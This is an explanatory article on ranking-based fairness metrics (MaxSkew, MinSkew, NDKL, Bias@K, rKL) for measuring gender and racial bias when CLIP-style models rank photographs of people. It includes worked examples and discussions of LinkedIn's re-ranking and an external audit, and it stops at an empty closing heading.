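# Measuring gender and racial bias in vision-language models with ranking metrics: MaxSkew and NDKL

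## How a vision-language model ranks photographs of people

MaxSkew and NDKL measure gender and racial bias in image search. Researchers apply them to vision-language models, which can search uncaptioned photographs because they represent images and text in a form that allows direct comparison. A user types a line of text, and the model scores every photograph against it and ranks them from highest score to lowest. When the text describes a person without mentioning gender or race, such as "a photo of a smart person", a researcher can count how many people of each gender or race appear near the top. MaxSkew and NDKL measure how far those proportions are from a distribution the researcher has chosen as fair.

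Most of this research concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI published in 2021, and models built like it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists ALIGN, BASIC and OpenCLIP among CLIP's successors. OpenAI's CLIP models also filtered the two billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B, one of OpenCLIP's main training sets, so CLIP's scores helped determine which images and captions OpenCLIP learned from.

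### From web captions to a shared space

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The networks' final steps make the two embeddings the same length (512 numbers in the ViT-B/16 version), so that a photograph and a sentence become points in the same space.

Before training, a photograph of a dog is no nearer to the word "dog" than to anything else. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how to train a model to bring matching images and text closer together. The researchers collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet, looking for text that contained at least one of 500,000 search terms and taking at most 20,000 pairs per term. They first tried training a model to predict the exact words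 that accompany each image, but this was slow because the text people write alongside images varies so much. They then gave the model the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text.

The batches were very large, at 32,768 image-text pairs each. Each image had one matching text and 32,767 non-matching ones, and each text had the same numbers of images. Training adjusted both encoders together to raise the similarity of the matching pairs and lower that of the roughly 1.07 billion non-matching pairs. After 32 passes through the data, the encoders placed images close to the texts that describe them.

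Two embeddings are close when their cosine similarity is high. If we picture each embedding as an arrow from the centre of the space, cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the arrows, not on their lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

Any regularity that helps to match texts with pictures lowers the training error, and the training procedure cannot distinguish visual facts from social patterns. If texts with the word "engineer" accompany photographs of men four times as often as photographs of women, a man's face is evidence about which text in a batch belongs to the picture. The encoders then make fewer mistakes if they place "engineer" closer to whatever photographs of men have in common. This can happen without gender labels. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs were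 unfiltered and uncurated, and that CLIP models learned many social biases from them.

The odd phrasing of the queries in bias tests is also due to the training data, where the text paired with an image was usually a full sentence and rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone raised accuracy by 1.3% on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Bias researchers adopted the template, so they search for "a photo of a smart person" rather than "smart".

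### One test from start to finish

The gallery is the fixed set of photographs that the model ranks. It might contain 1,000 photographs of faces, 500 labeled "man" and 500 labeled "woman". The test compares groups defined by gender, which is called the protected attribute. A test for race works the same way with more labels. The image encoder turns each photograph into an embedding once, and the researcher reuses the embeddings for every query.

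Next comes the text. "A photo of a smart person" is a neutral query, meaning one that the researcher assumes to have no legitimate link to gender. The text encoder turns it into a single embedding. The researcher computes its cosine similarity with each of the 1,000 image embeddings and sorts the photographs from the highest score to the lowest. Only then do the labels come in, and the model itself never receives them. The top of the list might look like this (the numbers are invented):

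| Rank | Cosine similarity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | man |
| 2 | 0.259 | man |
| 3 | 0.258 | woman |
| 4 | 0.257 | man |
| 5 | 0.256 | man |
| 6 | 0.254 | man |
| 7 | 0.253 | woman |
| 8 | 0.252 | man |
| 9 | 0.251 | woman |
| 10 | 0.250 | man |

The last step is to cut the list at some position k and count the people from each group above the cut, which is called the top k. With k at 5, there are four men and one woman, and with k at 10, seven men and three women. With k at 1,000, there are 500 of each however the model ranks them, because the top k is then the whole gallery. So a count means little without its k, and k has to be well below the size of the gallery.

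The similarity scores of the first and tenth photographs differ by only 0.012. Sorting discards the size of such differences, so two lists with the same order give the same count whether men lead by a small margin or a large one. This is reasonable enough for a study of search, since the person searching sees the order and not the scores. However, a large imbalance at the top can result from very small differences in similarity.

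A face does not show whether a person is smart, but the model can still rank photographs of faces by how well they match the word "smart". The order has to come from whatever was associated with the word in the training data, perhaps glasses, a serious expression, age or gender. The test records only the order, so it cannot separate these possible causes.

Real models produce lopsided lists. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, ran the "smart person" query on FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces, and CLIP's first five results were mostly men. Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, searched photographs of people at work. Their search for "bus driver" returned only men. For "engineer", they sorted the entire gallery by score, divided it into a hundred slices and found that the share of men tended to rise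 with the score, so the imbalance extended beyond the top few photographs. Such a search can return more men partly because the gallery contains more pictures of men. Using a gallery with equal numbers of men and women rules out that explanation.

### Why the order matters

Much of the concern about skewed image results goes back to a study of Google's image search, done years before CLIP. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) downloaded the top 100 images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and had three crowd workers label the people in every image. They kept the 45 occupations for which people could be counted clearly, excluding hairdressers, for example, because most of the pictures also showed a client. They compared the results with US labour statistics.

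The results were fairly close to reality but somewhat underrepresented women. For an occupation in which women hold half the jobs, the statistical model estimated the share of women in the images at about 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. Kay and colleagues also report that the images slightly exaggerated stereotypes, showing even more of the majority gender in occupations that were already unbalanced. The evidence for this is weaker, since the test that favoured a model with stereotype exaggeration over one without it gave p = 0.06.

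Their experiments bear more directly on ranking. For each occupation, they built pages of eight images and set the gender mix by choosing how many of the highest-ranking women and men to take from Google's list. Participants rated a page as a better search result when its mix matched the job's stereotype. A search company that balances its results may therefore get lower ratings from users.

To test whether such pages change beliefs, Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation are women, waited two weeks, showed them one of the manipulated pages and asked again. People's second estimates depended mostly on their first, but the page also had an effect. Its weight was 0.07, so replacing a page of men with a page of women would raise the average estimate by about seven percentage points. This is a small effect, but it came from looking once at eight pictures.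 The experiment could not test whether the effect of repeated exposure adds up over years of searching. For that, the researchers rely on cultivation theory, an account of how television shapes what viewers believe about the world.

A much larger later study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. It collected the top 100 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "physicist" and "neighbour". Among the 2,986 categories that could also be measured in news text, the images showed more men than women in 62%, and the text leaned male in 56%. In an experiment, 423 Americans searched for pictures of occupations, written descriptions of occupations, or unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Those who had searched for pictures of occupations afterwards linked the occupations more strongly with one gender. The difference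 was again modest, 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible).

These experiments concern the mix of people on the page, and none of them reordered the same faces to test the effect of position alone. But in any large gallery the ranking determines the mix. If a site shows 25 photographs at a time, a woman ranked 26th is absent from the first page. Position within the page probably matters as well. Kay and colleagues cite earlier research in which users took a search engine's ordering as a sign of quality. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), want fair shares at every cutoff in the list because a candidate's position can change how a user responds to them. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that women appeared lower than men in the image results for many jobs,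 so a count over the full set of results would have missed part of the difference.

### Two kinds of harm

A page of male bus drivers can do harm even if nobody in the photographs loses a job because of it. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a distinction from Solon Barocas and co-authors between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources such as work, credit or housing. Representational harm occurs when a system's output portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way and so affects what people believe about it. One of their examples is a search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. On their account, representational harm affects the standing of a whole group rather than particular individuals, so a test can look for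 it in photographs of strangers.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harm as often contributing to allocational harm, while also being damaging in its own right. The best experimental evidence that one leads to the other comes from Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They showed 130 Americans image results for four trades that few people know, such as "peruker" and "lapidary". Some pages of results showed 90% men, and others showed equal numbers of men and women. Participants picked a woman as the typical member of the trade 58% of the time after seeing the equal pages, compared with 31% after the mostly male pages. They also chose a woman over a man for a job in the trade more often after seeing the equal pages.

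That is a far bigger shift than Kay and colleagues saw, probably largely because of the choice of trades. Vlasceanu and Amodio deliberately picked obscure ones so that participants would have few prior beliefs about who does them, whereas everyone has some idea of who drives buses. The hiring decision was also hypothetical. The experiment makes it plausible that skewed image results affect who gets work, but it doesn't show how often or how strongly this happens outside the laboratory.

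Tests that rank face photographs with CLIP address representational harm. Berg and colleagues say they did not test for allocational harm, but they describe how it might follow if a recruiter came to favour the group that fills the results, or if an applicant saw no face like their own and gave up. Even within representational harm, readers need to know the query to interpret a count. If eighty of the top hundred photographs show men, the result flatters men at women's expense when the query is "a photo of a smart person", but reflects badly on men when it is "a photo of a criminal". Katzman and colleagues make the general point that the choice of measurement method does not reveal which harm researchers had in mind, so researchers have to state it.

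Geyik and colleagues developed MaxSkew and NDKL at LinkedIn for recruitment search, which ranks real candidates and where a low position may keep someone from getting an interview. In 2022, Berg and colleagues applied the metrics to CLIP, using galleries of faces instead of candidates.

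## Skew, MaxSkew and MinSkew

A count of men and women in the top k becomes a measure of bias only once someone has decided what the count should have been. Geyik and colleagues built that decision into their formula. The researcher first sets a target distribution, which is the share of the results that each group should have. Skew@k then compares a group's actual share of the top k with its target share:

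Skew@k = ln (share of the top k ÷ target share)

The score is 0 if the group has exactly its target share, positive if it has more and negative if it has less.

Geyik and colleagues give the example of a recruiter's search that matches 80,000 qualified candidates, 32,000 men and 48,000 women. They set the targets from this pool, so men should make up 40% of the results and women 60%. Suppose the top 100 contains 20 men and 80 women. The men's share is half their target (0.20 ÷ 0.40), so their skew is ln 0.5, or -0.693. The women's share is a third above their target (0.80 ÷ 0.60), so their skew is ln 1.333, or 0.288. Geyik and colleagues print -0.3 for the men, which is the base-10 logarithm of 0.5, although their formula specifies the natural logarithm. Base-10 scores are smaller in magnitude by a factor of 2.3, so code that follows the formula won't reproduce the printed value.

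Skew uses a logarithm so that over- and under-representation by the same factor get scores of equal size. Without it, a group with twice its target share would score 2 and a group with half its target share would score 0.5, so the first would look further from the fair value of 1. With natural logarithms, the scores are 0.693 and -0.693. Equal gaps in percentage points still give scores of different sizes. If the targets are equal and men have 63% of the results and women 37%, both are 13 percentage points from their target, but the men's skew is 0.231 and the women's is -0.301.

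### The two extremes

Skew@k is calculated separately for each group, so a test with seven racial groups produces seven values per query. Geyik and colleagues reduce these to two. MaxSkew@k is the largest Skew@k among the groups, which they describe as the "largest unfair advantage", and MinSkew@k is the smallest. In the recruiting example, MaxSkew is 0.288 and MinSkew is -0.693. The actual shares and the targets each add up to 100%, so one group can exceed its target only if another falls short. MaxSkew is therefore never negative and MinSkew is never positive. They reach 0 together, when every group's share equals its target.

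LinkedIn's published results use MinSkew, while most work on CLIP reports MaxSkew. With two groups and equal targets, the choice hardly matters because either number determines the other. With more groups, this is no longer true. For example, if a race test has seven groups with equal targets, one group could be missing from the results while the other six divide its places evenly. Each of the six would then have 16.7% of the results instead of 14.3%, so MaxSkew would be only 0.154, which on its own would suggest that the results were nearly fair.

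### From a score back to a share

Exponentiating a MaxSkew score gives the most favoured group's share of the top results as a multiple of its target share. Berg and colleagues report a MaxSkew@1000 of 0.233 for gender when CLIP ranks the faces in FairFace. Since e^0.233 is 1.26, the favoured gender has 1.26 times its target share, or about 63% of the top 1,000 if the targets are equal. Their score for race is 0.549, which corresponds to 1.73 times the target share. With seven groups and equal targets, the most favoured race has about 25% of the top 1,000 instead of 14%.

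| MaxSkew | Share of the favoured group, two groups | Share of the favoured group, seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 16% |
| 0.233 | 63% | 18% |
| 0.549 | 87% | 25% |
| 0.693 | 100% | 29% |
| 1.0 | impossible | 39% |
| 1.946 | impossible | 100% |

The table assumes equal targets, as does the 2023 paper *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, which sets every target to one divided by the number of groups. Some entries are impossible because a group's skew cannot exceed ln (1 ÷ target share), the value it reaches when the group has 100% of the results. With equal targets, this ceiling is ln 2, or 0.693, for two groups and ln 7, or 1.946, for seven. If the targets are unequal, the ceiling depends on which group is favoured. In the recruiting example, it is 0.916 for a page of only men and 0.511 for a page of only women.

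Comparing a gender score with a race score is therefore risky. CLIP's score of 0.549 for race is more than twice its 0.233 for gender, and the most favoured race exceeded its target by a larger factor than the most favoured gender did. But the gender score is 34% of its maximum, while the race score is only 28% of its maximum. Both comparisons are valid, so anyone who claims that a model is "more biased" on race than on gender should say which one they used.

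The gallery can lower the maximum possible MaxSkew further. If it contains 500 men and 500 women, a model can fill the top k with men only when k is 500 or less. At k = 800, the results must include at least 300 women, so men can make up at most 62.5% of them and MaxSkew cannot exceed 0.223. Geyik and colleagues list the dependence on k as a weakness of the metric, and it is one reason they also proposed NDKL, which covers the whole ranking. They suggest choosing k to fit the application, such as 25 for a site that shows 25 results per page.

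### When a group is absent

MinSkew has no lower bound. If a group has no one in the top k, its share is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. One such query makes the average over all queries infinite too. Geyik and colleagues note that the calculation may need an adjustment here but do not specify one. Programmers usually replace the zero with a small positive number, and the score then depends on which number they pick.

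The gender MinSkew in *DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023), a paper on debiasing, probably depends on a tiny number that the code substituted for zero. For CLIP on FairFace, with k at 1,000 and a set of negative captions, the paper reports an average MinSkew@k of -7.71. One woman among 1,000 results, against a target of about half, would give a skew of about -6.2. The average can be lower than that only if some captions returned no one of one gender and the code replaced the zero. The average MaxSkew@k for the same captions is 0.36. Results with only one gender would score roughly 0.7, so this can have happened for at most a little over half of the captions. Some captions therefore did return only one gender, but the size of the -7.71 average is mostly an artefact of the replacement number.

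MaxSkew avoids this problem because some group always has a share above zero. This is a practical reason to prefer it, but in the seven-group example above, excluding a whole race barely changed the score.

### Averages hide the direction

Published scores are usually averages over several queries. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, for example, averages over ten, which use words such as "evil" and "smart". The average doesn't show which group was over-represented. Suppose one model returns 63% men for "smart" and 63% women for "kind", while another returns 63% men for both. Both models have an average MaxSkew of 0.231, but the first reproduces a pair of stereotypes and the second favours men throughout, so they may need different remedies.

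Seth and colleagues saw this with race. For a second model, FLAVA, the average rose slightly after debiasing, from 0.31 to 0.37. They explain that the favoured group had changed from Middle Eastern to East Asian people, which the two scores alone do not show.

Bias@K keeps the direction. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, introduced it for searches of captioned photographs. They used the captions as queries after removing the gendered words, so that "a little girl" became "a little child". For each query they counted the top K images that show only men and those that show only women, ignoring all others:

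Bias@K = (men - women) ÷ (men + women)

The score runs from -1, if all the counted images show women, to 1, if they all show men. It is 0 if the split is even or there are no images to count. The scores are then averaged over all queries. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the search model SCAN had a Bias@10 of 0.396. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the share of counted images that showed men, which was nearly 70%. CLIP scored 0.359 on the same photographs, or 68%. Wang and colleagues found the score unstable for K below 5 and recommend Bias@10 over Bias@1.

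For a single query with equal targets and a gender label on every image, MaxSkew equals ln(1 + |Bias@K|), so the two metrics contain nearly the same information. Unlike MaxSkew, Bias@K works only for two groups. It also has no adjustable target, so a gallery with more men than women will tend to raise it even if the model ranks images at random. Its values are signed, so a query that favours men can cancel one that favours women when the scores are averaged over queries.

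The cancellation shows up in *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark in which models retrieve photographs of people in 23 occupations for captions such as "the doctor and their patient". The main results use 20 photographs per occupation, with equal numbers of masculine- and feminine-looking professionals. SLIP, a model similar to CLIP, had an average Bias@10 of 0.00 and an average MaxSkew@10 of 0.17, while CLIP's averages were 0.16 and 0.18. The two models have almost the same MaxSkew, although only CLIP leaned towards men overall.

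SLIP's average MaxSkew@10 of 0.17 is only slightly above what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that SLIP has strong biases in both directions that Bias@K conceals. If we shuffle 20 photographs, ten of each gender, the top ten will split five to five only about a third of the time, and the average MaxSkew@10 will be about 0.15. Chance affects the average Bias@10 less, because chance imbalances point in both directions and cancel out. Over 23 occupations, chance alone would normally leave that average within about 0.1 of zero, so CLIP's 0.16 is evidence of a real lean towards men, which its MaxSkew could not have established. Readers can tell these situations apart if a study reports both measures.

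### Other formulas with the same name

Two papers use the name MaxSkew for a different measure. Seth and colleagues report the top-k version as "MaxSkew@K", but they also report a plain "MaxSkew" that involves no ranking. To compute it, they take all images whose cosine similarity to the text is at least 0.1 and compare each group's share of that set with its share of the whole gallery. The number of images in the set varies by query. If every image meets the threshold, the set is the entire gallery and every skew is 0, regardless of order. A model change that raises or lowers all similarities equally can change this score without changing any ranking.

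*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) departs further from the original. The model classifies each face by choosing the best-fitting text from a fixed list, and "Max Skew" is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a particular label, divided by the smaller rate. If the model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminal, the score is (0.12 - 0.08) ÷ 0.08 = 0.50, meaning that Black men receive the label 50% more often. For race, the paper averages this score over all pairs of groups.

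This formula has no logarithm, target or ceiling. One reported race score is 5.28, far above ln 7, and one gender score is 1.19, above ln 2. MaxSkew@k with equal targets cannot exceed those limits, so a higher score is a sign that a paper used another formula. A score below the limit doesn't show which formula was used. The table below applies each formula to the same set of 100 images, with 60 men and 40 women, drawn from a gallery with equal numbers of both.

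| Measure | Score for 60 men and 40 women | Possible range with two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew@k | 0.182 | 0 to 0.693 |
| MinSkew@k | -0.223 | minus infinity to 0 |
| Bias@K | 0.20 | -1 to 1 |
| "MaxSkew" of Seth and colleagues | 0.182 | 0 to 0.693 |
| "Max Skew" of Al Sahili and colleagues | 0.50 | 0 to infinity |

The relative gap also does not reflect how common a label is. Rates of 12% and 8% give the same relative gap, 0.50, as rates of 0.12% and 0.08%, although the first pair affects a hundred times as many people. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore report the overall rate of each harmful label alongside the gap.

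### LinkedIn's use of the metric and an outside audit

In 2018 Geyik and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of users of LinkedIn Recruiter, a candidate search tool. Half saw candidates in the order of the model's scores, and the other half saw a list re-ranked to target the gender mix of all candidates who met the search criteria. The re-ranking algorithm fills the list from the top down. If a gender is about to fall below its target share, rounded down to a whole person, the algorithm adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that has not yet reached its maximum.

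The average MinSkew@100 went from -0.259 to -0.011, which means the less favoured gender went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. This improvement is close to guaranteed, since the algorithm enforces the same target shares that the metric is based on. The messaging results are more informative. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and candidates accepted about as many, with no statistically significant change in either. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

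The first independent check came years later, when Behzad, Devic and colleagues published *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* at AAAI (2026). Without LinkedIn's knowledge, they used the cheaper Recruiter Lite subscription to collect rankings of around 26,000 candidates for 78 queries between December 2024 and May 2025. Forty queries were job titles such as "civil engineer". The other 38 were detailed searches based on real job advertisements, and most were narrow enough to retrieve the full list of candidates, which let the researchers estimate the target. The gender they inferred from first names matched their manual labels in 95% of 5,700 profiles. The race they inferred from full names matched much less often, and they consider MinSkew unreliable for race in their data.

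MinSkew was well below LinkedIn's published figure at every page boundary the study tested. The study's model of 328 measurements from 72 queries gives an average of -0.360 for the top 25 and -0.213 for the top 100, so the less favoured gender had about 70% and 81% of its expected share. The 95% confidence interval for the top 100, from -0.273 to -0.152, includes the -0.259 that LinkedIn measured before it introduced re-ranking. In the 12 queries with the most complete data, the less favoured gender was consistently women.

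Some of this shortfall arises because most target shares can't be matched exactly in a short list. With k at 3, the only possible shares are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Behzad and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the smallest skew attainable at each k from the size of the observed skew, and the pattern remained. Chance is a bigger issue, because MinSkew always picks the group that did worse. In a large pool with equal numbers of men and women, a random order would give an average MinSkew of about -0.19 for the top 25 and -0.09 for the top 100. The audit's figures are around twice as large, so chance is unlikely to explain them fully. But a random order would also fail the auditors' statistical test, which checks whether the average differs from -0.011. This makes it a poor test of whether the ranking is biased against anyone, though it is a fair test of whether LinkedIn's reported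 result still holds.

The gap between women's and men's skew is better evidence of bias than women's skew alone. For the detailed searches, the average Skew@25 was -0.144 for women and 0.040 for men. When the auditors shuffled the candidates from all their queries, the averages were -0.105 and -0.064. Women's skew was therefore only a little lower in the real rankings than in a random order, but the gap was more than four times as large. In the top 100, the gap in the real rankings was half what it was in the top 25.

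Behzad and colleagues read the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn probably still applies some re-ranking by gender, which works less well near the top. This is possible, but many of their lists contained fewer than 200 people, and the share of women in the top k has to approach their share of the whole list as k grows, with or without re-ranking. The researchers also had to leave out candidates outside the user's extended network, because Recruiter Lite hides their details. LinkedIn may have balanced a list that included those candidates, using different gender labels.

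## NDKL: scoring the whole ranking

MaxSkew@k ignores the order of the images within the top k. If the top 100 contains 50 men and 50 women, MaxSkew@100 is 0 even when all the men come first. Normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL), the second measure from Geyik and colleagues, compares the group shares with the target distribution after every position and takes a weighted average of the results.

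### KL-divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL-divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To calculate it for a set of search results, multiply each group's actual share by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its target share, then add up the groups:

KL-divergence = sum over groups of actual share × ln (actual share ÷ target share)

The logarithm in this formula is the group's Skew@k. The divergence at a position is therefore the average of the groups' skews, weighted by their actual shares. For the earlier example of 63% men and 37% women with equal targets, the divergence is 0.63 × 0.231 + 0.37 × (-0.301), or 0.034. The divergence is 0 when every group has its target share and positive otherwise.

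The divergence at k is a weighted average of the groups' skews, so it never exceeds MaxSkew@k. A missing group doesn't make it infinite, as happens with MinSkew, because that group's skew gets a weight of zero. But if a group has a target of zero and one member appears, the formula divides by zero. Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022) point out in *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* that this can easily happen when researchers combine attributes, for example in a group of men over 90.

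Small imbalances produce very small divergences. With equal targets, a 60/40 split has a divergence of 0.020 and a 70/30 split has 0.082, so doubling the distance from an equal split roughly quadruples the divergence. Cutting an imbalance from 70/30 to 60/40 lowers MaxSkew by 46% but the divergence by 76%. We should therefore expect a larger percentage fall in NDKL than in MaxSkew because of the formulas alone.

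### From rKL to NDKL

Yang and Stoyanovich introduced the idea of adding up divergences along a ranking in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016). *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey they wrote with Meike Zehlike, credits them as the first to formalise fairness measures that take rank into account. They reasoned that a higher position benefits a person more, so matching the population's group shares matters more near the top. To give the top more weight, they borrowed a method from nDCG, a common measure of search quality that divides the value of each result by a logarithm of its rank.

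Yang and Stoyanovich proposed three measures, including rND and rKL. rND adds up the plain difference between a protected group's share of the top results and its share of the whole list. rKL uses KL-divergence instead, which is smoother to optimise and works with more than two groups. They tried both on records of nearly 7,000 criminal defendants, with Black defendants as the protected group. When they ranked the defendants by predicted risk of reoffending, rND was 0.44 and rKL was 0.17. Ranking them by number of prior arrests instead lowered rND by about half, to 0.23, and rKL by about three quarters, to 0.04, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

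Geyik and colleagues adapted NDKL from Yang and Stoyanovich's rKL, changing four details. NDKL checks the shares at every position, while rKL checks them only at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on. NDKL uses the weight 1/log2(i+1) because the original, 1/log2(i), would require division by zero at position 1. Researchers can compare the shares with any target distribution they choose, not just the make-up of the full list. NDKL also divides the total by the sum of the weights, which gives an average divergence with no fixed upper limit, whereas rKL divides by the highest value possible for that list, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

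The older version, rKL, is still in use, and its name causes confusion. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) calls it "normalized discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence", which is almost the full name of NDKL. But rKL divides by the maximum, so its scores are not comparable with NDKL scores.

### Two lists of four

The calculation of NDKL has five steps:

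1. Take the first i results and find each group's share of them.
2. Calculate the KL-divergence of those shares from the target.
3. Multiply it by the weight 1/log2(i+1).
4. Repeat for every position i and add up the products.
5. Divide by Z, the sum of the weights.

Written as one formula, this is:

NDKL = (1 ÷ Z) × sum over i of (divergence at i ÷ log2(i+1))

Two models rank a gallery of two men and two women, with equal targets for each gender. One ranks them man, man, woman, woman, and the other ranks them man, woman, man, woman.

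| Position | Weight | Men's share so far, first list | Divergence | Men's share so far, second list | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.693 | 100% | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 100% | 0.693 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 67% | 0.057 | 67% | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The weights add up to 2.562 for each list. The weighted divergences add up to 1.159 for the first list, so its NDKL is 0.452. They add up to 0.721 for the second, so its NDKL is 0.282. MaxSkew@4 is 0 for both because each list as a whole is half men and half women. NDKL reflects a difference in order that MaxSkew@4 does not, although MaxSkew@2 also does (0.693 for the first list and 0 for the second).

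### Why a fair list does not score zero

The second list alternates perfectly, and no order of these four people scores lower, yet its NDKL is 0.282. Geyik and colleagues write that NDKL equals 0 when the actual and target distributions are identical at every position, but this cannot happen if two or more groups have positive targets. The first position holds one person, so one group has 100% of the results, and the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of that group's target. With equal targets for two groups, this is ln 2, or 0.693. The third position adds a smaller amount, because three people cannot split evenly into two groups.

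The minimum depends on the length of the list and the number of groups. The values below assume equal targets and a list that takes one person from each group in turn.

| Length of list | Lowest NDKL, two groups | Lowest NDKL, seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.282 | 1.328 |
| 10 | 0.162 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

An NDKL of 0.16 for gender is therefore the best possible result on a list of ten but indicates considerable imbalance on a list of a thousand. On a short list, the race score can be high even if the ranking is as fair as possible. Random ordering raises the average score above the minimum. Over all possible orders of the two men and two women, NDKL averages 0.339.

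This may help explain a puzzling result in *They're All Doctors* (Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested a version of CLIP on FairFace and on PATA, a set of photographs of people in 20 kinds of scene. Gender MaxSkew was higher on FairFace (0.26, compared with 0.18 on PATA), but gender NDKL was higher on PATA (0.23, compared with 0.15 on FairFace). The paper used a cutoff of 1,000 for skew on FairFace and a cutoff of 24 for at least some of the skew scores on PATA. If the NDKL lists were as long as these cutoffs, the lowest possible NDKL was about 0.006 on FairFace and 0.09 on PATA.

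### How much the top of the list counts

The weights fall quickly at first and then very slowly. In a ranking of 10,954 images, the size of FairFace's validation set, the first position has a weight of 1, the hundredth 0.150, the thousandth 0.100 and the last 0.075. The first 100 positions have about 2% of the total weight and the first 1,000 about 13%, compared with 0.9% and 9% if all positions were weighted equally. The bottom half has about 45%.

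These percentages understate the influence of the top images because each weight applies to every image ranked down to that position. The first image is part of all 10,954 comparisons, and the last is part of only one. Even so, an imbalance confined to the top of a long list has little effect on the score.

NDKL can give a lower score to a ranking whose first page of results is far more skewed. Suppose 10,954 faces, half of them men, are ranked in two ways, with equal targets for men and women. In the first ranking, the top 100 are all men and everyone else is spread evenly over the remaining positions. In the second, men make up a steady 65% of the upper half and 35% of the lower half. The first ranking has the highest possible MaxSkew@100, 0.693, compared with 0.262 for the second, but its NDKL is only about 0.02, compared with about 0.03 for the second.

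Stopping the calculation at k changes this. With k = 1,000, the first ranking scores about 0.17 and the second about 0.05. The cutoff also raises the maximum score. Over a full ranking of equal numbers of men and women, NDKL cannot exceed about 0.44, even if all the men come first, because the shares must even out by the end. Cut off at 1,000, it can reach 0.693. It is fair to call NDKL top-weighted when the list is short, but over a gallery of thousands it mostly measures how thoroughly the model separates the groups.

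Papers do not always make the cutoff clear. Berg and colleagues define NDKL over the entire ranked list, but they report a gender NDKL of 0.688 on FairFace for one unsuccessful debiasing attempt. A full ranking of a gallery with nearly equal numbers of men and women could not produce that score, so they almost certainly used only the top part of the list. To compare NDKL values across papers, readers need to know the length of the list as well as the targets.

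The choice of positions matters just as much for rKL. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) calculates it only at cutoffs 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, so the first two cutoffs carry 61% of the weight. In NDKL over 1,000 results, the first 100 positions carry 17%.

If NDKL's weights are meant to represent the attention of someone scrolling through results, they are too flat. Sakai and colleagues cite two earlier groups who made this objection to logarithmic weights. When Sakai and colleagues have no data on relevance, they use weights that shrink by 15% at each position, so the first ten positions carry 80% of the total weight, compared with 0.5% under NDKL in a list of 10,954. They also replace KL-divergence with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite when a target is zero because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

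*FAIR* (2021) instead proposes replacing the divergence at each position with 1 / (1 + divergence). Higher scores then mean fairer results, with a maximum of 1. The aim is to reward fairness near the top, but the weights stay the same, so the lower positions of a long list still dominate the score.

### Which group has the advantage

When two groups have equal targets, swapping their labels never changes NDKL. The rankings "man, man, woman, woman" and "woman, woman, man, man" both score 0.452, so the score doesn't show which group the ranking favours. Geyik and colleagues and Berg and colleagues both acknowledge this limitation. As with MaxSkew, readers need each group's skew to see the direction of the bias.

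When the targets are unequal, the score does depend on which group is underrepresented, and it can hide harm to small groups. Suppose the targets are 90% for one group and 10% for another. If the smaller group is missing from the results so far, the divergence is ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.105. If the larger group is missing, it is ln 10, or 2.303. Excluding the smaller group entirely therefore adds less than a twentieth as much to the score as excluding the larger one.

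In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022), Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in rKL and most of the other measures they plotted. They warn that a ranking can score as nearly fair even when it puts a small minority last.

### Comparisons with other measures

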